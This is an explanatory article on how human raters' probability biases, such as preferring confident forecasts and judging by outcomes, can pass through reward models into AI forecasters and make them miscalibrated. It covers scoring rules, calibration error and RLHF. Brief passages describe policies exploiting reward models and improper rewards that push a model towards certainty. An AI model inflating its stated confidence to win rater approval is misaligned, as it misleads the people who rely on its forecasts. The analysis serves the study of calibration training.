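# Rater probability biases and the training of calibrated AI forecasters

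## Probability forecasts, scoring rules and reward models

Language models can answer questions about the future with a probability, and developers can train them to forecast better. Part of the training signal may come from people who compare or grade a model's outputs, called raters, labelers or annotators. People misjudge probabilities in fairly regular ways, and a model trained on their ratings can learn the same mistakes.

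Suppose a model is asked in April whether a certain bill will become law by the end of June, and it produces two answers. Both cover the same facts and are equally well written, but one gives a probability of 70% and the other 95%. A rater has to choose the better answer before the outcome is known, so the rater must rely on their own estimate of the bill's chances or on a feeling about which answer sounds more like an expert's. Either way, the choice becomes part of the training data.

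### Calibration, and what it leaves out

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic system. Of the patients to whom it assigns a 70% chance of a disease, about 70% should have it. An overconfident forecaster states probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies are. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 rain forecasts that show this overconfidence. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

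A model that answers nine questions in ten correctly while claiming 60% confidence each time is accurate but badly calibrated. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Where it rains on 30% of days, saying "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) calls this the climatological forecaster. In the paper's simulation of 10,000 forecasts of a continuous quantity, it passed the standard calibration check as well as an ideal forecaster who used all the current information.

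The climatological forecaster lacks sharpness, which is the concentration of the forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, sharp forecasts are probabilities close to 0 or 1. Gneiting and colleagues recommend as much sharpness as calibration allows. They point out that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the events. The rater in April can therefore see that the 95% answer is sharper than the 70% answer, but nobody can tell yet whether that sharpness is justified.

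### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Brier wanted one that would not tempt weather forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, into announcing something other than what they believed. The Brier score in its usual modern form is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

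q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q, so only honest reporting minimizes the expected loss. With q = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, about 0.27 for 95%, and 0.30 for 100%. Because the penalty depends only on the distance between p and q, the 95% answer about the bill has a better expected score than the 70% answer if the bill's true chance is above the midpoint, 82.5%, and a worse one if it is below. To rank the two answers correctly, a rater would have to judge which side of 82.5% the true chance is on.

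A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Absolute distance, |p − y|, is not proper, although it looks as sensible as squared distance. With q = 0.7, a forecaster who honestly reports 0.7 expects to lose 0.42, while one who reports 1 expects to lose only 0.30. The zero–one score, which checks only whether the forecast fell on the correct side of 0.5, is proper but not strictly proper. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, it cannot distinguish two forecasts on the same side of the threshold, so 70% and 95% would receive the same score.

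The other common strictly proper rule is the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes errors at extreme probabilities much more heavily than the Brier score does. With q = 0.7 and natural logarithms, an honest forecaster has an expected loss of 0.61 and one who says 95% has an expected loss of 0.93. A forecaster who claims certainty has an infinite expected loss, because the event sometimes doesn't happen. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) therefore suggests that the Brier score may suit problems where overconfidence is less dangerous.

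Proper scoring rules all reward forecasters for reporting their true beliefs, but Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 20%. The Brier score slightly favours the first, while the log score strongly favours the second. For a model that will never be perfectly calibrated, choosing a rule therefore partly means choosing how much overconfidence to tolerate.

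Raw scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Someone who always states the base rate p gets an average Brier score of p(1 − p), and meteorologists measure skill against that figure, as *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) does. Brier's own illustration used ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. They scored 0.19, against 0.42 for saying "30%" every time, so the forecasters had removed more than half of the baseline loss. (Brier summed the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which makes these figures double the modern ones.)

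### Expected calibration error

A Brier score mixes calibration with the ability to tell one case from another. Researchers who want calibration by itself usually report the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort forecasts into bins by stated probability, often ten bins of equal width, and compute

ECE = the sum over bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|.

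If a model assigns a 95% probability to each of a hundred events and seventy of them happen, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.25. A low ECE does not show that forecasts are useful. Suppose half of all days have a 90% chance of rain and the other half have a 50% chance. A forecaster who gives the correct chance each day and one who always gives 70% both have an ECE of zero in the long run, but the first has a better expected Brier score (0.17 versus 0.21).

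The main weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. For example, a model might make half its forecasts at 60%, for events that happen 90% of the time, and half at 90%, for events that happen 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0.30 with ten bins but zero with two bins split at 50%, because all the forecasts then fall in one bin, where the average forecast and the average frequency are both 75%. Chatterjee and Barber show that no estimator of ECE is reliably accurate, however large the sample, without some assumption about how smoothly true frequencies vary with stated probabilities, so choosing better bins is not enough to fix the problem. Their substitute needs no bins. It sorts the forecasts by stated probability and averages the products of neighbouring errors.

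When a model's forecasts take only a few round values, each value can be its own bin, which removes much of this problem. But according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), measured ECE falls as the test set grows even if the model's calibration stays the same, so figures from test sets of different sizes are not directly comparable.

### From comparisons to a reward model

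The standard method of training on human judgments, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), doesn't apply any of these scores to the forecast itself. It starts from a model that can already follow instructions and then takes three steps. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes an early version in detail.

Raters first compare answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The training data record which answer in a pair the rater chose and which the rater rejected, but not the reason, and usually not the strength of the preference. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative shown.

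The developers then fit a reward model, typically a language model altered so that it outputs a single number r for a prompt and an answer. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparison, which sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. For each pair, training lowers the loss

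−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This loss is again the log score, now applied to raters' choices, so it rewards accurate forecasts of which answer raters will prefer. If 73% of raters would prefer the 95% answer about the bill, the best-fitting reward model scores that answer about one point higher than the other, which correctly predicts the raters' choices. The bill's actual chances affect the loss only through whatever the raters knew about them.

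In the last step the developers optimise the policy, which is the name for the language model in training. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from its starting point. A large β keeps the policy close to home. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is only a stand-in for what they want, and a policy that pushes too hard on it will find answers that score well for bad reasons. The penalty does limit how far a policy can follow a rater's bias, but it restrains good lessons just as much. The algorithms differ in other ways too, and some rescale the rewards within each group of answers to one question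 (group normalisation), which can affect calibration by itself.

### Where the reward comes from

Rewards can come from an answer key instead of a rater's opinion. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, a program can compare the model's final answer with the key and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Lambert describes how this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, became central to training reasoning models, mostly without a learned reward model. It removes raters' taste from the reward but doesn't guarantee calibration. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, observe that a 1-or-0 reward encourages guessing, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer and a confident mistake gets no extra penalty. The form of the reward causes this problem, regardless of who or what supplies it.

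The natural source of reward for forecasts is the event's resolution, when the question's outcome is ruled on. Human forecasting tournaments have long worked this way. Waghmare and Ziegel mention Good Judgment Open, which uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, which uses the log score. For the bill, the reward would arrive around the start of July instead of in April, and it would be noisy. Suppose 70% is exactly right. The bill then passes seven times in ten, and a forecast of 95% gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 70% (0.0025 against 0.09). The other three times, it gets a much worse score (0.90 against 0.49). The 70% forecast scores better on average but worse in most individual cases, so a model can learn calibration from resolutions only over many questions.

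A scoring rule is a formula that needs an outcome from a separate source. The outcome can come from an answer key or a resolved event, and where neither exists, a developer might use a rater's best guess instead. The formula is then still proper, but it steers the model towards the rater's beliefs.

### Random and systematic error

Neither noise in a reward nor mistakes by raters are necessarily a problem. Suppose again that 70% is the better answer about the bill, and that raters often make mistakes but in no preferred direction, so that 60% of them still choose it. In a thousand comparisons on similar questions, the observed share will be within a couple of points of 60%, and the reward model will give the better answer a lead of about 0.4. More attentive raters would have produced a larger lead, but the better answer still ranks higher, and more data makes that ranking more secure.

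Now suppose that 60% of the raters choose the 95% answer because they like confident answers. The arithmetic is the same, but the wrong answer takes the lead. Collecting ten thousand comparisons instead of one thousand would only measure this mistaken preference more precisely. The error is systematic, meaning that it points the same way on average, so more data of the same kind does not remove it.

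Agreement among raters does not distinguish the two situations. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which its paper calls quite high. That level of agreement somewhat limits how careless the raters could have been, but a shared bias also makes raters agree.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a systematic error in reward models. They took pairs of identical answers, attached a random high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy and a low score (0 to 3) to the other, and had reward models rate both. The models consistently gave more reward to the high-confidence copy, even for answers that the original dataset marked as the worse of a pair. Leng and colleagues also note that the comparison data behind reward models generally contains no stated confidence scores, which means few raters can have taught this preference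 by choosing between numbers. Raters' preference for assured prose might have carried over to the numbers, or the preference for high scores might come from the underlying language model.

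## How people judge probabilities and other people's forecasts

The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested favoured high confidence scores, possibly because human raters favour confident answers. Psychologists have studied how people judge probabilities and forecasts in two ways. Some ask people for their own probabilities and compare the answers with the facts or with the rules of probability. Others show people somebody else's forecast and ask how good it is. A rater choosing between the 70% and the 95% answer about the bill has to do both, first forming some idea of the bill's chances and then judging the answers. The rater can make errors at either step, but the judging matters more, because a rater who knows nothing about the bill still has to pick an answer.

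### Errors in people's own probabilities

The best-known error is overconfidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) summed up the early research by calling people "rather poorly calibrated". People are right more often when they feel surer, but their stated probabilities are far from their hit rates. In a 1977 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had people answer general-knowledge questions and state the odds that each answer was right. When participants gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were wrong more than one time in ten, while a calibrated person would be wrong about once in a thousand.

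People are more overconfident on harder questions, a pattern psychologists call the hard–easy effect. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. Participants got 53% right, barely better than guessing, but their average confidence was 68%. On easy questions, where people get more than about 80% right, they tend to be underconfident.

These results replicate, but researchers disagree about what they mean. Quiz writers favor questions with surprising answers, so their questions are harder than they look. When Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues drew questions at random from a defined set, such as pairs of German cities, overconfidence largely disappeared. The hard–easy effect is also partly arithmetic, because someone whose confidence is always around 70% will look overconfident on questions they get right 50% of the time and underconfident on questions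 they get right 90% of the time.

The finding that people are overconfident about ranges has held up better. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value, and about 43% of the true values fell outside. People also overestimate probabilities when they can see the data. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)*, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen gave participants a frequency distribution. Participants sensibly predicted the most likely outcomes, but overestimated how likely these were.

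Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common an outcome is. In 1973 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed people short personality sketches, supposedly drawn from a pool of engineers and lawyers, and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. One group was told that 30% of the pool were engineers, and the other that 70% were. The first group's average answer was 50%, and the second's was 55%. By Bayes' rule, if 50% is right for a sketch from the first pool, the answer for the same sketch from the second pool should be about 84%. Later work confirmed that people underweight base rates but seldom ignore them, and that they use them more when they draw the sample themselves. For the bill, the relevant base rate is the share of similar bills that become law, which is easy to forget after reading a vivid account of the bill's sponsors.

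The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, to 142 undergraduates and asked which was more probable, "bank teller" or "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". 85% chose the second. In 1982 they also tested a forecasting version on 115 professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave higher estimates, about 0.5% against 0.14%, although its scenario was a special case of the first. The Linda result replicates well. Asking how many out of 100 such women fit each description greatly reduces the error,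 but Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, one of the effect's main critics, later found in joint experiments that this wording does not always eliminate it.

In a related error, people who estimate the chances of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, often give totals far above 100%, according to *The Binary Additivity of Subjective Probability Does not Indicate the Binary Complementarity* (2000). With two outcomes, the estimates usually add up to 100%, but the paper argues that the underlying feelings of certainty may not. In one of its experiments, participants who gave numerical probabilities before making a choice chose more consistently than those who didn't. Asking raters for their own estimate before they see the model's might therefore change which answer they prefer.

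People give small probabilities too much weight. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 Israeli pounds and a certain 5 pounds, which have the same expected value, 72% chose the gamble. A 2020 replication in 19 countries found broadly the same pattern across the pair's questions, though some of the effects were weaker. The participants knew the odds, so this is strictly an error in using a probability rather than in estimating it. People who instead learn the odds by drawing outcomes one at a time tend to underweight rare events.

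The last of the classic errors is optimism. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked students to compare their chances of various life events with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated their own chances about 15% higher than their classmates' for good events and 20% lower for bad ones. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn later argued that some of this pattern can arise without bias. If a few people carry most of the risk of a disease, for example, most people really do have a below-average risk. Raters have little personal stake in most forecasts, so a more likely problem is that they prefer one outcome, such as a bill passing. But a 2007 review by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found that wishes affect people's yes-or-no predictions more reliably than their stated probabilities.

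These errors can bias raters in different directions. An overconfident rater who leans towards "it will pass" will overestimate the bill's chances, so the 95% answer will look right. A rater who overweights small probabilities will worry about the remaining 5% and may prefer the 70% answer. Base-rate neglect can raise or lower an estimate. Some of these errors will cancel out over a mixed set of questions, so research on people's own probabilities doesn't by itself predict that raters will favour overconfident forecasts. The experiments on how people judge forecasters give a clearer answer.

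### Higher numbers and bolder forecasts

*Predicting the weather or the economy?* (2015) summarises eight studies by Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince of how people react to forecasts of 70% and 30%. The forecasts concerned events such as a basketball win, a rise in a share price or the publication of a book. Participants judged the 70% forecast more accurate, and thought the forecaster who gave it was more confident and trustworthy and had done more research. But a 30% chance that Team A wins is a 70% chance that Team B wins, so people can't judge a forecast's quality from the number alone. Bagchi and Ince's explanation is that people think about the event the forecast names and neglect the alternative.

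This is a preference for high probabilities rather than extreme ones. A forecast of 5% is as sharp as one of 95%, but a rater with this bias would presumably find it less impressive. For rare events, where low probabilities are usually right, the bias would favour forecasts that are too high.

Other research suggests that people prefer more extreme forecasts. In *Why is p = .90 better than p = .70?* (2001), Gideon Keren and Karl Halvor Teigen argued that lay people want definite predictions, which are easier to act on, and care less about calibration. In 2004, Paul Price and Eric Stone tested a choice similar to the rater's. Participants compared two financial advisers who gave probabilities that various shares would rise, one moderate and well calibrated, the other more extreme and overconfident. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more.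 Price and Stone called this the confidence heuristic. Teigen and Juanchich, in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (2024), describe its empirical support as consistent and cite a successful replication from the same year.

*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) gives a possible reason for the preference. It reports 16 studies of single-number predictions, such as tomorrow's high temperature, and finds that the first bit of error bothers people most and each further bit bothers them less. People therefore prefer a good chance of being exactly right to a small average error. For example, if a random number generator produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, most often 5, then predicting the mean, 3.2, minimises the squared error but can never be exactly right, so someone who mainly wants to be right will predict 5.

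Dietvorst did not study probabilities, but it is easy to work out what the same attitude would do to them. Let the penalty for a forecast p be the square root of its distance from the outcome, √|p − y|, so that each extra unit of error adds less than the one before. If the bill's true chance is 70%, the expected penalty is

- 0.7√0.3 + 0.3√0.7 ≈ 0.63 for a forecast of 70%
- 0.7√0.05 + 0.3√0.95 ≈ 0.45 for a forecast of 95%
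- 0.3 for a forecast of 100%.

A rater who graded this way would reward certainty over honesty, as the absolute-distance score does, but more strongly. Raters may grade probabilities this way, but that is a guess.

People also prefer precise forecasts. In *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, participants chose between companies that forecast rain. Before seeing results, they preferred a precise forecast to an ambiguous one by odds of about 3.6 to 1. After seeing the results, they still preferred it by 2.9 to 1 and judged it more accurate by 2.6 to 1. But *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty* reviews evidence that people want only as much precision as a question reasonably allows. They expect an exact figure for someone's chance of living a given number of years, but would probably distrust one for the chance of a "substantial drop" in unemployment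 "in the foreseeable future".

Preferring a bold forecaster can be reasonable. In an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, students imagined two people predicting the height of the next person to walk into a room. One said over 6 feet 8 inches, the other said under, and the person turned out to be 6 feet 7. Among students who didn't have to explain their choice, 56% thought the forecaster who wrongly said "over" was the better one. That choice is defensible because hardly anyone is close to that height, so a forecaster who expected someone that tall probably had relevant information. Similarly, a forecaster who says 95% may have better information than one who says 70%, so a rater who knows nothing else has some reason to prefer the 95% answer. But this inference only works if forecasters reserve high confidence for cases where they have good evidence.

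### Evidence that people accept uncertainty

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) provides the strongest evidence against a general preference for certainty. It reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, most of whom predicted sports results for money. Participants received advice before each prediction, and afterwards they rated it or chose between advisers. The advice was always good because it came from betting markets. Gaertig and Simmons varied how certain the advice was ("The Chicago Cubs will win this game" or "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win this game") and, separately, how confident the adviser sounded.

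Participants did not mark advisers down for giving numerical probabilities or ranges of outcomes, though they did for beginning with "I am not sure, but". *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's account of the results, reports that participants rated "a 57% chance" above the flat statement that the Cubs would win, and rated "I am X% confident that" about the same as the flat statement. More than 80% chose an adviser who gave approximate chances over one who gave flat statements. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) notes that participants did dislike "probably", even from an adviser who otherwise sounded confident.

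*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) measured whether people act on uncertain advice. In 12 studies, 17,615 participants made a prediction and then saw a forecast from a statistical model or a human adviser. In most of the studies, they then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the forecast. Some saw only a best guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In all but one study, people followed the advice at least slightly more often when it came with a range, though not every difference was statistically significant. Neither the width of the range nor the quality of the advice made a clear difference.

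In nine studies with 2,784 participants, Teigen and Juanchich found that people often trust "it is certain that X" less than plain "X". In their pilot study, one speaker gave the distance between two towns, and another gave a distance and added "I am certain". 58% of participants thought the speaker who didn't add this was more confident. Saying "certain" can suggest that the claim is open to dispute, or that the speaker is relying on judgment instead of facts.

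So people don't dislike uncertainty as such, and a model should not lose raters' approval for stating a probability instead of a flat prediction. But the rater of the two answers about the bill is choosing between two probabilities, and may or may not prefer the larger one. The 2018 experiments mostly compared a probability with a statement that had no number in it. Only one result bears more directly on the rater's choice. In a laboratory study, the preference for uncertain over certain advice was stronger when the stated probability was larger, which suggests that people favour confidence. Gaertig and Simmons's 2018 paper concludes that advisers have no realistic incentive to be overconfident, which seems too strong. An adviser whose estimate is 57% could exaggerate by saying "80%" without going as far as "the Cubs will win", and the experiments didn't test whether people would have rewarded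 that.

Gaertig and Simmons discuss earlier evidence that people prefer overconfident advisers to calibrated ones, at least when they can't easily check the advisers' accuracy. Raters who judge a forecast before the event are in this position. Confident advisers can lose credibility when people learn that they were wrong. Having raters grade forecasts after the events have resolved creates other problems, although it might seem safer for this reason.

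### Grading after the result is known

Yeung (2014), in *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, tested how people grade a probability once they know what happened. Six of the seven experiments used American crowd workers, who often do rating work, and one used students in Beijing. In the first, 112 crowd workers imagined a fellow student predicting a football game between universities A and B. Half read the prediction "B has a 30% chance of winning", and half read "A has a 70% chance of winning". B then won. The two predictions mean the same thing, and both have a Brier score of 0.49. But 52% of the workers who read the prediction about A called it wrong, compared with 21% of those who read the one about B. Their average accuracy ratings on a nine-point scale were 3.3 and 4.9, respectively.

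People judge a forecast more favorably if it names the event that happened, whatever probability it gives. Yeung calls this the congruency effect. The Beijing students showed the same gap in ratings (4.0 against 5.6), although the difference in how many called the prediction wrong was not statistically significant. The effect also appeared when the forecasts were about elections instead of football, and when participants were asked whether the prediction was right instead of whether it was wrong.

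In a later experiment, people used a seven-point scale to rate a prediction about a student council vote under both possible outcomes. For each outcome, the table shows the average rating from the people who saw that outcome first.

| Forecast | Vote passed (Brier score 0.09) | Vote failed (Brier score 0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| "70% chance it will pass" | 5.97 | 2.64 |
| "30% chance it will fail" | 3.79 | 3.74 |

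With the first wording, the ratings changed with the outcome much as a scoring rule's scores would. With the second, they hardly changed, even though the forecast did far better when the vote passed. Raters found a low probability equally mediocre whether or not the event happened.

Yeung found no significant overall difference between the two wordings when weighting the two outcomes equally, but in practice the outcomes are not equally frequent. If 70% is the correct probability, the first wording earns an average of 0.7 × 5.97 + 0.3 × 2.64 ≈ 5.0 points and the second only about 3.8. A forecaster could gain more than a point by always naming the more likely event, without changing any probability. This habit is harmless in itself, but it shows that the grades were only loosely tied to the quality of the forecast.

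The congruency effect can also reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Participants chose between two investment analysts, one who had said that a company had an 80% chance of going public and one who had said that it had a 15% chance of not going public. The company stayed private. The first analyst's forecast was slightly better (a Brier score of 0.64 against 0.72), and Yeung balanced the analysts' other predictions, but 66% of participants chose the second analyst. Explaining that the two versions of a forecast were equivalent helped only a little. In the last experiment, people rated a forecast, read the other version, and rated the original again. About three-quarters agreed that the versions were logically equivalent, but more than half left their rating unchanged, and the gap between the groups shrank only from 1.2 points to 0.7. Written guidelines for raters might therefore reduce this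 bias without removing it.

Verbal probabilities can also suggest whether to act. In two experiments with 258 and 601 online participants, a financial adviser said either that a share was "unlikely" to rise substantially or that it had "about a 20% chance" (25% in the second experiment). Participants imagined acting on the forecast and then learned what the share did. They found the adviser who had given a number more credible when the share rose, and the one who had said "unlikely" more credible when it fell. "Unlikely" sounds like a recommendation not to buy, while a 20% chance of a large gain may sound like a reason to consider buying. The format made no difference for high probabilities ("likely" versus 70% or 75%).

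The second of these experiments also measured how clearly each forecast seemed to recommend buying or not buying. The forecast's numerical error was correlated with the adviser's credibility, but not after the researchers controlled for whether a clear recommendation had turned out well. Participants seem to have judged the advice they read into the forecast. This is limited evidence about whether people notice numbers, because the numerical forecasts took only two values, so the experiment could not show whether participants would have distinguished 75% from 95%.

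### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 with medical decisions and gambles. Participants rated a surgeon's decision to perform a risky heart operation higher if they read that the patient survived than if they read that the patient died, though the surgeon had the same information in both cases. When asked directly, participants said that the outcome shouldn't count. In 2023, a preregistered replication with 692 online participants found a larger effect than the original.

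With forecasts, it is harder to say when attention to the outcome is a bias. A rater who grades a 70% forecast that a bill will pass more highly when it does pass isn't necessarily making a mistake, because the Brier score also uses the outcome. But it is a mistake to treat a single result as strong evidence about the quality of the reasoning, since a careful analysis that arrives at 70% is no worse if the bill fails.

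Even a rater who applied the Brier score perfectly could favor overconfidence when choosing between two answers. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, an answer of 95% scores better than an answer of 70% whenever the event happens, so the rater would choose it seven times out of ten. A record of which answer won doesn't show how much worse the 95% answer scored the other three times.

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once the rater knows the outcome. In Fischhoff's 1975 experiment, students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Those who didn't know how it ended gave a British victory an average chance of about 34%. Those who had read that the British won, but had to judge the chances from the same description, said about 57%. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found a modest average effect of 0.39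 standard deviations. A rater judging a 70% forecast that a bill will pass may therefore see it as timid if the bill passes, because passage now seems inevitable, and careless if the bill fails, because the warning signs now seem obvious.

Hindsight can change which of two forecasts raters prefer even if it doesn't bias their estimates on average. Suppose that raters who would have put the bill's chance at 70% in April remember it as 85% after the bill passes and as 35% after it fails. If seven in ten such bills pass, their estimates still average 70%. But 85% is closer to 95% than to 70%, so whenever a bill passes, they choose an overconfident forecast of 95% over one of 70%.

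### What to expect from a rater of numerical forecasts

The safest prediction is that raters will reward a confident manner. Even the experiments most favourable to uncertain advice found that people penalised "I am not sure", and a model could avoid this penalty by dropping the phrase without changing its probabilities. Raters who know the result will probably also favour forecasts that name what happened, and give the result too much weight when judging the reasoning.

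People probably prefer a forecast of 95% to one of 70% when the outcome is still unknown, but this is less certain. Price and Stone's study of advisers is the closest parallel, and most of the other evidence is indirect. The idea that people simply dislike probabilities looks wrong for numerical forecasts. People do make errors in their own estimates, but the direction of those errors depends on the question.

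Raters' numerical skill will matter as well. In Yeung's experiment with the two analysts, participants who chose the better forecast averaged 5.4 out of 8 on a test of numerical skill, while those who chose the worse one averaged 4.4. Even basic statements of probability can confuse people. When researchers asked people in several European cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant, the most common interpretation was that it would rain for 30% of the time. Developers can at least test for numerical skill when hiring raters.

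Task layout can matter as much. When the worse analyst came first on the page, 35 of 44 participants chose that analyst, but when the better analyst came first, participants split almost evenly, 20 to 21. Shuffling the order of the answers would turn the position effect into random error, but it would not remove a preference for the forecast that names the right event.

In most of these experiments, students or online participants read a sentence or two about an imaginary forecaster. Raters of language models often read several paragraphs of argument, and the stated probability may be a small part of what they judge. Good arguments could distract them from the number or help them see that it is too high. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the direction of raters' biases than about their size.

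## How a rater's bias passes into the reward

Experiments can show that raters lean towards confident forecasts without showing what a model would learn from them. Arithmetic helps to work that out. The four raters below are imaginary, each with one peculiarity, and their round numbers are not measurements. For each rater, suppose that a model answers many questions whose true probability is q, tries different forecasts p, and settles on the p that earns the highest average reward. If the reward encourages honesty, that p equals q.

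### A rater with compressed beliefs

Start with a rater who prefers whichever forecast is closest to their own belief, and whose beliefs are too moderate. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* uses a formula from Zhang and Maloney for distortions of this kind:

Lo(belief) = γ Lo(q) + (1 − γ) Lo(p₀).

Here Lo(p) is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), p₀ is the one probability that the rater gets right, and γ is the slope. When γ is below 1, the rater overestimates small probabilities and underestimates large ones.

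With p₀ = 0.5, the last term is zero, and a slope of 0.5 means the rater takes the square root of the odds. If the true probability is 0.9, the odds are 9 to 1, but the rater believes they are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. A forecast of 75% therefore gets the highest reward, and the model learns to be underconfident. For the bill with a true chance of 70%, the rater believes the chance is about 60%. They correctly choose the 70% answer over the 95% answer, but they would also choose a 60% answer over the 70% one.

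A slope above 1 has the opposite effect. With γ = 2, the rater squares the odds and puts the bill's chance at 84%, just close enough to 95% for the overconfident answer to win.

Under compression, more likely events still get higher probabilities, so the model can still tell them apart. Anyone who knew the slope of the compression could undo the distortion, but raters' comparisons may not reveal the slope.

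### A rater who likes confidence

Now take a rater who knows the true probability and penalises squared error, but who also enjoys confidence. For forecasts above one half, their grade is

−(p − q)² + λp,

where λ is the strength of the taste for confidence. The derivative is −2(p − q) + λ, so the grade peaks at p = q + λ/2. With q = 0.7 and λ = 0.2, the best forecast is 80%.

If the rater treats a forecast below 50% as confidence in the opposite outcome, every forecast moves 10 points away from 50%. Events with a true chance of 90% or more get a forecast of 100%. A forecast between 40% and 60% never earns the highest expected reward, even for a coin toss.

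A developer could easily miss this bias because the rater still chooses correctly between the 70% answer, which they grade 0.14, and the 95% answer, which they grade about 0.13. Only a third answer at 80%, which the rater would grade 0.15, would reveal the bias. The rater would need a λ above 0.25 to choose 95% over 70%.

The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested behaved as if λ were large. When the researchers attached a high confidence score to the worse answer in a pair and a low one to the better answer, the models gave the worse answer the higher reward much more often than they did without confidence scores.

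### A rater who grades by distance

Another rater waits until the event resolves and grades each forecast by its plain distance from the outcome, |p − y|, which is not a proper score. The expected distance is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q − (2q − 1)p.

For q = 0.7 the expected distance is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at 100%. Since the formula is a straight line in p, the best forecast is always 0% or 100%. Even a true chance of 51% gets a forecast of 100%, so the model learns to answer every question with certainty. This happens because the median minimises expected distance, and the median of a yes-or-no outcome is either yes or no.

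*Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) gives the same rule in another form as an example of an improper score, where the forecaster's reward is the probability they gave to whatever happened. This mistake is easy to make, even without a human rater. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that a recently proposed reward for language models, based on the absolute difference between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, isn't proper. The smoothing probably helps, though, because if it averaged enough outcomes to recover q itself, an honest forecast would minimize |p − q|.

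### An accurate rater who records only a choice

Finally, suppose a developer finds a rater with no bias. This rater waits until the bill's outcome is known, works out both Brier scores correctly, and picks the better forecast, but the training data contain only that choice, not the scores.

| | Bill passes (70% of cases) | Bill fails (30% of cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of "70%" | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
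| Brier score of "100%" | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Rater's choice | "100%" | "70%" | "100%" in 70% of cases |

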